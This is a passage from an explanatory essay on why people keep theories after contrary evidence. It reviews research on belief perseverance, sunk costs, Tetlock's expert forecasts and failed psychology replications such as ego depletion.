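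Careless answers have a similar effect. If 90% of one party's supporters and 10% of the other's accept a claim, the gap is 80 points. If half the people in each party answer at random, the figures become 70% and 30% and the gap shrinks to 40 points. People who struggle with a questionnaire therefore seem more moderate than they are. People who follow politics closely are also more likely to know which answer their party expects.

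Motivated reasoning may still be at work, but a survey taken at one time can't distinguish a clever person who argues away the evidence from one who has seen different evidence. To tell them apart, researchers have to show people the same evidence and compare how they respond. In the best experiments of this kind, greater cognitive ability has made people more accurate without making them more partisan.

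### Political data and home-made theories

All these experiments concern opinions that people mostly picked up from others. A participant who reads a table about handguns has not built a theory of crime, will probably never see the table again, and chooses between two answers that the experimenter wrote. Someone defending an elaborate theory has to invent a way to save it, as Le Verrier did when he calculated where Vulcan should be. Numeracy tests measure little of that skill. Perkins's task comes closer because his participants had to come up with arguments, and the abler ones produced more for their own side.

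So ability may still help people defend their own theories, even if it doesn't bias them when they read data. To find out, an experimenter could ask people of varying ability to explain a puzzle, show them a result that contradicts their explanation, and record how many ways they think of to save it and how sure of it they remain. The experimenter would also need to know the right answer, since an able person who keeps a theory after a failed prediction may be keeping a good one.

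## Does the work put into a theory make it harder to give up?

Someone who has worked on a theory for years has usually explained it many times, to themselves and to others, and has given it time they can't get back. Either could make the theory harder to abandon, because an explanation can make a belief seem plausible even without the original evidence, and dropping the theory may seem to waste the time spent on it. Psychologists have good evidence that explaining something helps a belief survive. They have also shown that past investment affects people's choices, but they have rarely tested whether it affects people's beliefs.

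### Beliefs that outlast their evidence

It is usually hard to say how far a person should change their mind when a theory runs into trouble. But it is fairly clear that if all the evidence that led someone to a belief turns out to be invented, their confidence should go back to what it was before they saw it.

Ross, Lepper and Hubbard (1975), in *Perseverance in self-perception and social perception*, asked 60 high-school girls and 144 women at university to tell real suicide notes from fake ones, and told them that they had done well or badly. The researchers then revealed that they had fixed the scores at random before the task began. Participants understood this, but those given high scores still rated their ability higher than those given low scores did, and expected to do better in future. In one of the two experiments, observers who watched the whole session, including the revelation,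 also kept their first impressions of the participant, although they were judging somebody else and had no pride at stake. When the researchers also explained how first impressions can survive such a revelation, participants' false beliefs about themselves mostly disappeared.

Anderson, Lepper and Ross (1980), in *Perseverance of Social Theories*, tested a more general belief, about whether good firefighters take risks. Stanford students read about one successful and one unsuccessful firefighter and how each had answered questions that offered a risky and a cautious choice. For half of the students the successful man took more risks, and for the other half he took fewer. In the first experiment, every student who read the cases wrote an explanation of the link between risk-taking and success. The researchers then told most of them that the evidence was made up, that other students had seen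 the opposite link, and that the researchers themselves did not know the truth. These students' beliefs weakened, but not by a statistically reliable amount.

The second experiment, with 60 students, tested the effect of writing an explanation. Some students wrote one before learning that the cases were fictitious, some learned this without having written one, and some did neither. All then estimated how often successful and unsuccessful firefighters would choose the risky answer to five new questions. The table gives the average difference between the two estimates, in percentage points. A positive number means the students expected successful firefighters to take more risks.

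| | Saw that risk-takers succeed | Saw that cautious men succeed | Distance between the two groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never learned the truth, wrote no explanation | 42.1 | −38.5 | 80.6 |
| Learned the truth after writing an explanation | 37.1 | −30.5 | 67.6 |
| Learned the truth, wrote no explanation | 26.1 | −9.9 | 36.0 |

The gap between the two groups was still 84% of its original size among students who had written an explanation, and 45% among those who hadn't. If the revelation had worked fully, the gap would have shrunk to about zero.

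These figures are rough, because each average comes from only ten students. The experiment also had no group that wrote an explanation and never learned the truth, so writing may have strengthened the belief from the start rather than helped it survive the revelation. An earlier study with the same materials also found that the belief survived, and other experiments found the same for false impressions of how persuasive or logical a person was. Lepper or Ross took part in all of these studies, so they are not independent checks.

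Afterwards the students could describe the revelation correctly, and none suspected a trick. They thought the link was real even without the evidence. One who had seen the successful man take more risks warned the researchers that "it will be impossible to convince anybody that the true relationship is negative".

Their explanations show why. Students who had seen cases in which risk-takers succeeded often described a brave firefighter saving people while a cautious one stood by. Students who had seen the opposite described a firefighter who weighed the dangers before acting. Both stories are believable, and neither mentions the two invented cases, so discrediting the cases leaves the story unchanged. In the first experiment, students who gave a general reason of this kind held on to their belief more strongly than students who only restated what the two men had answered. In the second experiment,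 the same tendency was too weak to be reliable.

Anderson and colleagues accept that some of this persistence may be reasonable, since even worthless evidence can lead people to think of a real cause they had overlooked or remember a case from their own lives. But the researchers had randomly assigned the students to opposite links between risk-taking and success as a firefighter. Each half found its own link convincing, though at most one could be true. If people could have explained the opposite result just as easily, being able to explain this one should not make them more confident in it.

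Anderson and New suggest in *Argument availability as a mediator of social theory perseverance* that a person's belief depends on which causal arguments come to mind most readily. If so, a person who has only explained why a theory is true could weaken that belief by explaining why the theory might be false. Anderson studied this remedy, which he calls counterexplanation, in *Inoculation and counterexplanation debiasing techniques in the perseverance of social theories*.

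### Explanations that hide exceptions

Explaining can also change how people treat evidence against a belief. In the first study in *How Do People Revise Inconsistent Beliefs?*, 62 people explained everyday contradictions. For example, they read that worried people find it hard to concentrate, that a particular person was worried, and that this person could concentrate well. Of the explanations the researchers could classify, 83% changed the general rule, for instance by adding that people with good ways of coping can concentrate anyway. The other 17% questioned whether the person had really been worried.

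These people did not insist on keeping the general claim unchanged. But adding an exception is a mild way to give up a rule, because the person can go on using it everywhere else. In five studies, Khemlani and Johnson-Laird (2012), in *Hidden conflicts*, found that people who had explained a contradiction were then worse at noticing it than people who had only judged which of the events was more surprising. The psychologists concluded that explaining had led people to read the rule as holding by default, so that one exception no longer conflicted with it.

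A rule that holds by default is weaker than a rule without exceptions. Khemlani and Johnson-Laird's participants seem to have started treating strict rules as defaults without keeping track of the change. Someone who does the same with a theory could explain away several failures and sincerely report that the theory has never failed.

In *The Hazards of Explanation*, Williams, Lombrozo and Rehder (2013) tested how explaining affects people who are still learning a pattern. In their first experiment, 240 people learned to sort ten descriptions of vehicles into two made-up types, the Dax and the Kez. Each vehicle had its own colour, so people could learn the types by memorising ten colours. They could also use a pattern, because one type suited cold places and the other hot ones. For half of the participants the pattern always held, and for the rest it failed for two of the ten vehicles. After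 each answer, the researchers gave the correct type and asked some participants to explain it and others to say whatever they were thinking.

When the pattern had exceptions, 52% of the people who explained failed to sort all ten vehicles correctly within 15 rounds, compared with 25% of those who only thought aloud. The explainers were better at learning which features went with the pattern but worse at learning the colours. When the pattern always held, explaining did no harm and may have helped slightly.

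In a second experiment, 164 people learned which of ten imaginary individuals often gave to charity. Those who explained each individual's behaviour as they learned made more mistakes than those who expected to explain it later, provided that the patterns linking age and personality to giving had exceptions. The extra mistakes were mainly about the exceptions and persisted through all five rounds, even though participants were told the right answer each time.

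Williams and colleagues think asking "why" leads people to look for a broad pattern, which often helps them learn. An apparent exception in real data may just be a mistake, and someone who pays attention to every exception will miss patterns that are mostly right. Explaining can also help people change their minds when the evidence against a belief is strong enough.

These experiments support the idea that working out why a theory is true makes it harder to drop. They don't show that an elaborate theory is harder to drop than a simple one, because none of them compared the two. In the firefighter experiments, a one-page story was enough to produce the effect.

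### Throwing good money after bad

Economists usually advise people to ignore sunk costs. Arkes and Blumer (1985), in *The Psychology of Sunk Cost*, reported the best-known evidence that people don't follow this advice. They had a ticket seller at the Ohio University Theater charge the first 60 buyers of season tickets either the full price of $15, $13 or $8, in random order. The researchers excluded six people who were buying as couples and counted the tickets that the other 54 used.

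| | Full price ($15) | $2 off | $7 off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buyers | 18 | 19 | 17 |
| Average tickets used, first five plays | 4.11 | 3.32 | 3.29 |
| Average tickets used, last five plays | 2.28 | 1.84 | 2.18 |

In Arkes and Blumer's study, chance decided who paid more for the same right to see a season of plays, and those who paid full price went more often for the first six months. The result is less solid than its fame suggests. The difference was reliable only when Arkes and Blumer looked at the first half of the season separately and tested only for a difference in the direction they expected. People who saved $7 went about as often as people who saved $2, though they had paid $5 less.

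Another of the paper's findings may have a different explanation. Students imagined that they had bought a $100 ski trip to Michigan and a $50 trip to Wisconsin for the same weekend, and that they expected to enjoy Wisconsin more. Just over half (33 of 61) chose Michigan, which Arkes and Blumer attributed to the larger sunk cost. But about half (44 of 86) also chose Michigan in a version where they had won a free trip and were told only what each one was worth. These students had spent nothing, so they may have taken the higher price as a sign of quality.

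The clearest result came from students who imagined that they were president of an airline company and had spent $10 million developing a plane that radar could not detect. When the work was 90% complete, a rival began selling a faster and cheaper one. Of 48 students, 41 would have spent the remaining money to finish the plane. Of 60 others, who read that the company had not yet started and could spend its last $1 million on the same project, only 10 would have gone ahead.

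Arkes and Blumer thought people continue because stopping would look wasteful. They also drew on prospect theory, Kahneman and Tversky's account of how people weigh gains and losses. In that theory, each further loss hurts a little less than the one before, so a person who is already well behind will risk losing more for a chance to break even.

Later experiments used real effort. In Ronayne, Sgroi and Tuckwell (2021), *Evaluating the sunk cost effect*, participants worked at a task to earn a lottery ticket and could then swap it for a clearly better one, but 23% kept the ticket they had worked for. People tend to value whatever they already own, but this accounted for only about a third of the effect.

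People usually put more time than money into a theory, and the sunk-cost effect may be weaker for time. The marketing researcher Dilip Soman reported this in 2001, and a replication with 821 Americans, *Sunk Cost Effects for Time Versus Money*, also found that sunk time and sunk money affect people differently.

Replacing a theory may also mean undoing work, which people dislike in itself. Cho and Critcher's *Doubling-Back Aversion* (2025) describes four studies with 2,524 people. In some, participants walked through a virtual world and could reach their goal sooner by turning back. In others, they listed words beginning with one letter and could switch to an easier letter. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *A Common Cognitive Bias Gets a Name, Definition*, about 75% of people in one study switched to the easier task when the researchers presented it as a change, but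 only about 25% did when the researchers described it as going back and starting again. People were put off both by losing their progress and by feeling that more of the task lay ahead.

A scientist who has to abandon half-finished work may feel much the same. But Cho and Critcher's participants were choosing a route or a task, and a person can refuse to turn back even when they know it would be quicker.

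### Does past spending change what people believe?

Arkes and Blumer tested belief directly in one experiment. They gave the two airline stories to new students and asked how likely the plane was to succeed financially, on a scale from 0 to 100. The average answer was 41 among the 76 students whose company had already spent the $10 million and 34 among the 82 whose company had spent nothing.

Sunk-cost belief would produce a result like this, but the difference is only 7 points. Students could also reasonably have given a project that was 90% complete a better chance of success than one nobody had started, because it was closer to having something to sell. Arkes and Blumer could not tell whether the students spent more because they were optimistic or became optimistic to justify spending more.

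Effort justification is the tendency to value something more after suffering for it. In 1959 Elliot Aronson and Judson Mills studied college women who were about to join a discussion group. Some first read obscene words aloud to a male experimenter, some read milder words, and some read nothing. The women then listened to a recording of a deliberately dull discussion, and those who had read the obscene words rated it highest. Aronson and Mills attributed this to cognitive dissonance. The later research on fraternity hazing mentioned earlier did not find a similar effect.

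Even if effort justification makes people like a group more, it may not make them believe a claim more. Arkes and Blumer also doubted that it explains the sunk-cost effect, because people who keep putting money into a failing investment seldom seem to enjoy it.

A person can also invest their reputation. Charles Laughead had announced the flood to the newspapers before he said "I can't afford to doubt." In 1955 Morton Deutsch and Harold Gerard asked students to judge the lengths of lines after hearing other people give wrong answers. Students who had already written down and signed their own judgement repeated the wrong answers less often. In this experiment commitment helped students keep to the correct answer, and the researchers recorded what students said, which may differ from what they privately thought.

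In a 2011 paper on identity and morals, the economists Roland Bénabou and Jean Tirole model why people might protect a belief they have put work into. They treat beliefs about oneself as assets. In their model, people are unsure what they really value and work it out partly from what they have done. Someone who has given years to a cause therefore has comforting evidence that the cause matters to them. The more they have given, the more they stand to lose by doubting the cause, so they may keep giving even when it achieves very little.

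In Erik Eyster, Shengwu Li and Sarah Ridout's model, people care partly about real results and partly about having a story in which their past choices make sense. A simplified example shows why this makes sunk costs matter. A man has paid $100 for a concert he values at $120, and a snowstorm makes the journey as unpleasant as losing $150. Going is worth 120 − 150 = −30 to him and staying home is worth 0, so he should stay. But if he stays, he has no story in which buying the ticket was sensible, and he regrets the $100. If he goes, he can tell himself he loves concerts enough to justify both the ticket and the journey.

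Suppose a man has a $100 concert ticket, but going would now leave him $30 worse off than staying home. If he gives a weight of 0.7 to real results and 0.3 to avoiding regret over the wasted ticket, going scores 0.7 × (−30) = −21 and staying scores 0.3 × (−100) = −30. He goes, and ends up overestimating how much he likes concerts. If the ticket had cost $50, staying would have scored −15 and he would have stayed home. A researcher who continues with a failing theory could come to overrate its promise in the same way.

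These models show that people with certain motives would protect their investments, but not how many people have those motives or how strong they are. There is little direct evidence that sunk costs change belief in a theory. To test this, researchers could give some people a finished theory, have others work hard to arrive at the same one, and measure everyone's confidence before and after its prediction fails. The firefighter experiments came fairly close, because writing a one-page explanation takes some effort. But the students who wrote one had both worked harder and thought of more reasons. The first experiment hints that the reasons mattered more, since students whose explanations didn't include a general reason gave up their belief more readily.

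### When it makes sense to carry on

In *Sunk costs, rationality, and acting for the sake of the past* (2004), the philosopher Thomas Kelly, whose argument about scrutinising unwelcome evidence came up earlier, disputes both that people often take sunk costs into account and that it is irrational to do so, according to *Redeeming sunk costs* (2020). Crooked Timber's *Sunk Costs* (2004) summarises his main idea as the claim that what people do now can redeem what happened earlier, by changing its significance. Marginal Revolution's *When is it rational to honor sunk costs?* (2004) quotes an example in which other people have made great sacrifices for some goal, and a person prefers that those sacrifices not be in vain. That preference is about the past, but it is not obviously foolish, and it can give the person a reason to finish the work.

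Kelly's argument justifies actions better than beliefs. A biologist may continue a dead colleague's research so that the colleague's efforts will have led to something. Those efforts give her a reason to run the next experiment, but they don't make the colleague's theory any more likely to be true. She could run the experiment even if she thought it would probably fail.

*Proxy measures, sunk costs, and Chesterton's fence* points out that a large past investment is a sign that someone once thought the goal was worth it, perhaps after more thought or with better information than anyone has now. A scientist who returns to an old project and can't remember why she chose its odd design therefore has some reason to trust her earlier self. But this applies only to reasons she has forgotten, because treating her past effort as further evidence would count the reasons she remembers twice.

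Future benefits can also justify persisting. Arkes and Blumer discuss a person waiting for a bus who wonders whether to take a taxi. The minutes already spent are a sunk cost, but the bus is probably closer than when the person arrived, so it can be sensible to keep waiting. Someone may also use a sunk cost on purpose, as in the Prindle Institute (2022) example of buying a concert ticket in advance to make sure of going. *Are Sunk Costs Fallacies?* argues that many supposed sunk-cost errors by individuals are not errors, and that the convincing cases mostly involve organisations.

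People often have a similar reason to keep a theory, because a replacement takes a lot of work to build. Suppose an ecologist has spent eight years on a model that forecasts the number of fish in a lake, and this year's forecast is badly wrong. Repairing the model would take 3 months, with a 0.5 chance of producing reliable forecasts. Building a new one would take 24 months, with a 0.8 chance. If reliable forecasts are worth 40 months of work to her, the repair is worth (0.5 × 40) − 3 = 17 months and the new model is worth (0.8 × 40) − 24 = 8 months, so she should repair the old one. Neither calculation includes the eight years she has already spent, although that work is why the repair would be quick.

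Now suppose several repairs fail, and the chance that the next one will work drops to 0.2. Trying it is then worth (0.2 × 40) − 3 = 5 months, so she should start again. If she keeps making repairs because she can't bear to lose eight years of work, she commits the sunk-cost fallacy.

Her confidence in the old model is a separate matter. If seven of its eight yearly forecasts came true, that record is evidence for the model, and it would be equally strong evidence for a colleague who took over the model yesterday with all her data and notes. Suppose the colleague gives the model a 0.4 chance of being basically right and she gives it 0.7. She may know something that isn't in the notes, such as a fault in the nets one cold spring. If she can't name anything like that, her extra confidence may come from the years she has spent on the model, or from having explained so often why it works.

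## What do experts and scientists do when their theories fail?

Someone who misreads a table about handguns in an experiment loses nothing by it, but political analysts and scientists have theories of their own, and often reputations that depend on them. The psychologist Philip Tetlock spent almost twenty years collecting forecasts from 284 people who commented or advised on politics and economics for a living. In *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), he compared the forecasts with what happened and described how the experts reacted when they were wrong.

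### Scoring the forecasts

A typical question had three possible answers, such as a government losing ground at the next election, holding its position or strengthening it. The expert rated the likelihood of each from 0 to 10, with the three ratings adding up to 10. Tschoegl and Armstrong (2007), in *Review of Philip E. Tetlock, Expert political judgment*, count 82,361 forecasts, while Tetlock and the journalist Dan Gardner give a figure of about 28,000 predictions in Cato Unbound's *About this Issue* (2011). Both figures are probably right, since 82,361 ratings at three per question would make about 27,500 questions.

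A single forecast of 70% is neither right nor wrong, so Tetlock scored each person's forecasts together. Calibration measures whether events happen as often as the forecaster says. Discrimination measures how well the forecaster separates events that happen from events that don't. Suppose an analyst gives fifty events an 80% chance and thirty of them happen, and gives another fifty a 20% chance and fifteen happen. To be calibrated, she should have said 60% and 30%. The average squared gap between her forecasts and these rates is (0.2² + 0.1²)/2 = 0.025, where 0 is perfect calibration. She is overconfident, but she can discriminate, because the events she thought likely happened twice as often as the others.

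Someone who always gave each of the three outcomes a one-third chance would be perfectly calibrated, since one in three happens, but would never distinguish likely outcomes from unlikely ones. Tetlock used this strategy, nicknamed the dart-throwing chimpanzee, as a baseline, and the average expert did only slightly better. Simple rules that predicted more of the same beat the average expert, and formal statistical models beat everyone. Berkeley undergraduates did far worse than the experts, as Collins points out in *Tetlock's Expert Political Judgment*, though summaries of Tetlock's book seldom mention this.

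### Hedgehogs and foxes

Experience, qualifications, political ideology and access to classified information made little difference to the accuracy of experts' forecasts, but thinking style did matter. Tetlock called the experts hedgehogs or foxes, names he took from the philosopher Isaiah Berlin, who had quoted an ancient Greek line that the fox knows many things and the hedgehog knows one big thing. Hedgehogs explained most events with a single favourite idea, were confident in it, and often called outcomes certain or impossible. Foxes combined ideas from several sources and qualified their conclusions. Gardner and Tetlock write that hedgehogs used the word "moreover" more often, while foxes more often used "however".

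Tetlock's *Expert Political Judgment* reports that experts who drew on many ideas ("foxes") forecast modestly better than random guessing, while those who relied on one big theory ("hedgehogs") did worse than it. Hedgehogs did worst on long-range questions within their own specialities.

Tetlock also measured how far experts revised their views. He asked them beforehand how confident they were in their own account of a situation, how likely an event was if that account was right, and how likely it was if a rival account was right. These answers and Bayes's theorem determine how much an expert's confidence should change once the outcome is known.

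Suppose an analyst is 70% sure that a regime is basically stable. She thinks it has an 80% chance of lasting five years if she is right and a 20% chance if her rivals are. If the regime falls within five years, her confidence should drop to about 37%. Tetlock calculated that foxes surprised by an outcome moved about 59% of the distance they should have, and hedgehogs about 19%. A fox in the analyst's position would end near 50% and a hedgehog near 64%. In some of the exercises hedgehogs moved in the wrong direction, one of the few signs in this research of people becoming more confident in a belief after it fails.

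Even foxes fell well short, and both groups tended to calculate the odds of an event as if their own account were certainly true. Many experts also misremembered their forecasts, saying afterwards that they had given the actual outcome a higher probability than they had, so they saw no failure to learn from.

### "I was almost right"

Experts who had been confident and wrong rarely said that their theory was at fault. Tetlock found several standard defences:

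- The predicted event almost happened.
- It will still happen, and only the timing was off.
- An outside shock intervened that no theory of politics could have foreseen.
- The conditions attached to the forecast never came about.
- It was the right mistake to make, because the opposite error would have been more dangerous.
- Politics is too unpredictable for anyone to judge a theory by one forecast.

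Experts who had predicted in the late 1980s that the Soviet Communist Party would stay in power were especially likely to believe afterwards that the hardliners' coup against Mikhail Gorbachev in August 1991 had nearly succeeded. Experts who had predicted that Canada would break up could point to Quebec's 1995 referendum, in which 49.4% voted for sovereignty.

Each of these defences is a rescue, and some are reasonable. A referendum that close is evidence that Canada really could have broken up, so someone who had given it a 50% chance needn't feel embarrassed. But experts used the defences for their own predictions, and Collins notes that almost none of them excused other people's failures as near misses. Tetlock gave a 1998 paper on the subject the subtitle *I Was Not Almost Wrong But I Was Almost Right*. An expert who excuses his failures as near misses should also admit that some of his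 successes were nearly failures. Otherwise he gains confidence from a mixed record, like the defender who remembers ten auxiliary assumptions after a failure and only one after a success.

In the chapter *Theory-Driven Reasoning about Plausible Pasts and Probable Futures in World Politics*, Tetlock also found that the defences helped mistaken experts stay confident in their views, and that experts rarely switched theoretical camps.

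Tetlock tested some of the excuses. If hedgehogs exaggerated certain dangers on purpose because a missed war is worse than a false alarm, they should have scored as well as the foxes under a system that punished missed wars more heavily. He tried such adjustments, but the hedgehogs still scored worse. Hedgehogs also said that they understood long-term trends better than events over a few years. Collins replies that their ideologies differed so much that only a few of them could be right.

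### Objections to the division

Hedgehogs and foxes are two ends of a continuous scale, and Gardner and Tetlock describe them as overlapping groups. Tetlock could not assign people to think like one or the other, so the difference in accuracy might come from something else that distinguishes them. The economist Bryan Caplan thought Tetlock had been hard on experts generally, because Tetlock asked difficult questions and offered only sensible answers to choose from. Random guessing would have done much worse if one option had been absurd, such as a million per cent growth in national income. The experts were also filling in an anonymous survey and may not have thought for long.

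The average of the hedgehogs' forecasts was about as accurate as the average of the foxes'. It beat 95% of individual hedgehogs, while the foxes' average beat about 70% of individual foxes, because hedgehogs make large errors in opposite directions and averaging cancels many of them. Tschoegl and Armstrong argue that this makes hedgehogs useful. Tschoegl had worked as an economic forecaster for a bank in Tokyo, where his clients wanted to hear a range of views, so a pessimist who drifted towards the consensus would have been no use to them. On this account, some hedgehogs refuse to update because their job is to hold an unusual view, and they may have to believe it sincerely for clients to take it seriously.

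The economist John Cochrane defended hedgehogs in the same Cato Unbound exchange. He argued that economists mostly try to answer questions such as how much revenue a tax increase would raise, and that one well-understood principle is the best guide to them. His example was Milton Friedman, who said in 1968 that continued inflation would not keep unemployment down. The economist Robin Hanson replied that researchers could also score such forecasts by counting only those whose conditions came about. Tetlock agreed that someone should test Cochrane's idea, but warned that forecasters could always say the government had not adopted quite the policy they meant.

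One famous success is weak evidence for a thinking style. In WNYC Studios' *The Guessing Game*, Tetlock says that hedgehogs made more than their share of the most far-sighted predictions of the past fifty years but were less accurate on average. Winston Churchill was right about Nazi Germany, but he also firmly opposed self-government for India and once compared Gandhi to Hitler.

*The Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (Mellers, Stone and colleagues, 2015) analysed more than 150,000 forecasts that 743 people made about 199 events over two years in a later forecasting tournament. Accurate forecasters tended to score higher on cognitive ability, political knowledge and open-mindedness, and they revised their forecasts more often. This agrees with the better studies of ability and bias, in which abler people were more accurate without being more partisan.

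### Did the experts' theories have to be elaborate?

Tetlock's study is the closest test of the claim that people cling to elaborate theories, and the result does not support it. The experts who updated least, the hedgehogs, had the simplest theories. Gardner and Tetlock describe them as people who kept their analysis "simple and elegant" and ignored distractions, while foxes had complicated views and gave them up more easily. Hedgehogs did, however, elaborate their arguments for a forecast by adding more reasons that supported it.

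Tetlock scored experts on how they thought. He did not measure the complexity of their theories or compare theories of five assumptions with theories of fifty. A fox with many small ideas may easily drop one because the others remain, but that is weak evidence of how the same person would treat a large, connected theory of his own.

One of Tetlock's exercises does show detail misleading experts, especially foxes. He asked experts how likely Canada was to break up, and their probabilities for the possible answers added up to 1, as they should. When he split the answers into detailed stories about elections, referendums, recessions and bad feeling between the provinces, the probabilities added up to 1.58 on average, and to 2.09 among foxes. The totals rose because each story sounded plausible enough to deserve a fair chance. After the experts adjusted their figures to add up to 1, the foxes'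 answers were no more accurate than the hedgehogs'. People adding detail to a theory could make the same mistake, since every extra detail makes the whole less probable even when it makes the story more vivid.

### Psychologists and replications

Political experts rarely get a clear test of a theory, but scientists can repeat an experiment. For *Psychologists update their beliefs about effect sizes after replication studies* (2021), McDiarmid and colleagues followed research psychologists through four large replication projects. McDiarmid's dissertation, *Psychologists Substantially (But Insufficiently) Update Their Beliefs After Replication Evidence* (2021), describes 1,096 participants. They read summaries of studies that other teams were about to repeat, then estimated the size of each effect and the probability that it was more than trivial, meaning a *d* above 0.1. The *d* is the difference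 between two groups' averages divided by the typical spread of individual scores. The researchers also asked some of them to predict how much they would change their minds. After the replications, the psychologists gave their estimates again.

The psychologists had moved towards the new evidence by about as much as they had predicted, but less than a Bayesian who trusted the results would have. The shortfall was the same whether a replication should have raised or lowered their confidence, which suggests general caution rather than a wish to protect the original findings. The researchers found no evidence that psychologists became more critical of a replication when it went against them, or that those with a personal investment in a finding updated less. Those who scored higher on intellectual humility updated slightly more. UC Merced (2021), where one of the researchers works, took the results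 as a sign that behavioural scientists are less prone to motivated reasoning than some people fear.

Much depends on whether the psychologists had reason to trust the replications. Suppose a psychologist is 70% sure that an effect is real. A large, sound replication would miss a real effect only 5% of the time, and would correctly find no effect 95% of the time if the effect were not real. If the replication finds no effect, her confidence should drop to 11%. But suppose she thinks there is a 30% chance that the team botched the procedure, and that a botched experiment finds no effect 95% of the time whether or not the effect is real. Her confidence should then drop only to 44%. An observer who assumes she trusts the replication will conclude that she has revised her belief less than half as much as she should have.

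A psychologist can defend a theory after a failed replication by rejecting the auxiliary assumption that the replicators' procedure was sound. Defenders of a well-known theory of willpower did this in 2016.

### Ego depletion

In 1998 Roy Baumeister and three colleagues proposed that every act of self-control draws on one limited store of energy, and they called the result of using it up ego depletion. In one experiment, they sat hungry students in a room that smelled of freshly baked chocolate biscuits. Some could eat the biscuits, and others had to eat radishes instead. All then tried a puzzle that, unknown to them, had no solution. The radish eaters gave up after about 8 minutes, compared with 19 for the students who had eaten chocolate and 21 for a group who had been given no food.

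Hundreds of studies followed. In 2010 Martin Hagger and colleagues combined 198 tests and found an average *d* of 0.62, which would mean that a typical rested person outperforms about 73% of depleted people. Four years later Evan Carter and Michael McCullough reanalysed the same tests. They found signs that small studies with disappointing results had gone unpublished and that the true effect might be indistinguishable from zero.

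Hagger and Nikos Chatzisarantis then organised a replication in 23 laboratories, publishing the plan in advance. Participants watched words on a screen and pressed a key if a word contained the letter *e*. Those in the depletion group had to hold back from pressing it if the *e* was close to another vowel. The depletion group then did almost exactly as well as the others on a test of concentration.

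Baumeister and his frequent co-author Kathleen Vohs answered that the replication had used the wrong task. In the earlier version, people first crossed out every *e* for a while, forming a habit that a new rule then made them break. The replicators had left out this first stage, so nobody had a habit to resist. Baumeister and Vohs added that the organisers had turned down other procedures Baumeister had suggested. The complaint was awkward coming after the results, because he had gone along with the plan beforehand. But it implied that a better procedure would bring the effect back, which anyone could test.

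Vohs led that test herself. Experts on ego depletion helped choose two procedures, and 36 laboratories each used one of them. The planned analysis, published in 2021, again showed almost no effect. The data were about four times as probable if there was no effect as if the effect had the modest size the team expected. When the researchers included the people their own rules had excluded, a very small effect appeared, and it was larger among people who reported feeling tired. In the same year, Junhua Dang and colleagues published a replication from 12 laboratories, using a task in which people name the ink colour of words that spell other colours. They found a small effect, which rose to 0.16 after they removed people who seemed to be answering at random.

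| | Participants | Effect (*d*) |
|---|---|---|
| Hagger's review, 2010 | 198 published tests | 0.62 |
| Hagger and Chatzisarantis's replication, 2016 | 2,141 in 23 laboratories | 0.04 |
| Vohs's replication, 2021 | 3,531 in 36 laboratories | 0.06 |
| Dang's replication, 2021 | 1,775 in 12 laboratories | 0.10 |

The theory has changed in other ways too. In 2007 Baumeister and colleagues suggested that the limited store was glucose in the blood. Other researchers then found that people recovered their self-control after rinsing their mouths with a sugary drink and spitting it out, which puts hardly any sugar in the blood. Defenders now say that people conserve their energy long before it runs out, so a change of motivation can restore performance. This explains the mouth rinse but makes the theory harder to test, because a person who keeps going may have chosen to use more energy.

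Baumeister and three colleagues wrote in a 2024 review that researchers have firmly established that ego depletion replicates if the tiring task is long and hard enough. Others who worked on ego depletion have abandoned the theory or come close to doing so. Michael Inzlicht, who had studied it for nearly a decade, wrote in 2016 that his career had benefited from the work and that the effect might not exist.

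Nobody denies that hours of demanding work tire people out, but that was common knowledge before 1998. The theory's distinctive claims were that a few minutes of self-control measurably weaken the next effort and that a single limited store explains why. The large planned replications put the effect of brief tasks somewhere between zero and about a quarter of the size reported in 2010, and they give no particular reason to believe in the store. By Lakatos's standard the programme has been degenerating, because its defenders' most specific new prediction failed when one of them tested it. That verdict will need revising if longer tasks reliably produce a large effect in a replication of the same size.

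### Were the replicators doing it wrong?

Baumeister and Vohs's objection is common, and Many Labs 5, a project led by Charles Ebersole, tested whether it holds in general. Earlier, a large group of psychologists had repeated 100 published experiments in the Reproducibility Project. In 2015 they reported that 97% of the original experiments had found a statistically significant effect, but only 36% of the replications had. Daniel Gilbert and three colleagues replied that the replicators had often departed from the original methods. About 60% of replications succeeded when the original authors had endorsed the replication plan, compared with about 15% when they had not.

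Those figures may mean that the authors spotted real flaws in the plans, or that authors who already suspected their finding was fragile were less willing to endorse any plan.

Ebersole and colleagues picked ten of the experiments whose original authors had expressed concerns beforehand. Only one of the ten had replicated. The team revised each plan and had experts review it before collecting any data. They then ran the old and revised versions in several laboratories, with a median of about 1,280 participants per experiment.

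The experts' corrections made practically no difference. The results, published in 2020, are correlations, which run from 0 for no relationship to 1 for a perfect one. The median was 0.37 in the original studies, 0.04 with the criticised plans and 0.05 with the improved ones. A correlation of 0.37 accounts for about 14% of the differences between people, and one of 0.05 for 0.25%.

An author could still say that the reviewers had missed whatever really mattered, but that would be a new and weaker defense, because the reviewers could ask for anything they thought necessary. The project covered only ten experiments, so the replicators may well be at fault in some other failed replication. But a psychologist who wants to dismiss a replication for that reason now needs evidence about the particular case, and should not start with anything like the 0.3 chance in the example above.

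### Theories that fade away

A scientific theory can also disappear without anyone admitting it was wrong. *Theoretical Risks and Tabular Asterisks* (Meehl, 1978) describes how this happens in psychology. Psychologists become enthusiastic about an idea and apply it widely, contradictory results arrive, its defenders make ad hoc excuses, and eventually people lose interest. Meehl thought that researchers in fields such as social and personality psychology drop theories out of "baffled boredom", whereas theories in astronomy or genetics usually either become established knowledge or are refuted.

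When Meehl was a student around 1940, the journals were full of papers on "level of aspiration", what people demand or expect of themselves. Decades later, the textbooks he checked either left it out or gave it a couple of sentences, though no experiment had refuted it. Another example was the "risky shift", the idea that groups make riskier decisions than individuals. Dorwin Cartwright reviewed 196 papers from the 1960s. He concluded that nobody yet knew how real groups compared with individuals, and that the long search for an explanation had been misdirected.

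Meehl chose examples that suited his point, and he acknowledged twenty reasons why human psychology is hard to study. Still, fading differs from the stubborn defence that most researchers who study failed theories look for. A theory can fade without anyone changing their mind, because researchers only have to start working on something else.

### After a star scientist dies

The physicist Max Planck thought that a new scientific truth wins because its opponents eventually die and a new generation grows up with it. Pierre Azoulay, Christian Fons-Rosen and Joshua Graff Zivin examined a version of this idea in *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* (2019). They identified 452 eminent life scientists who died while still active in research, and compared their small fields with similar ones whose leading scientist was still alive.

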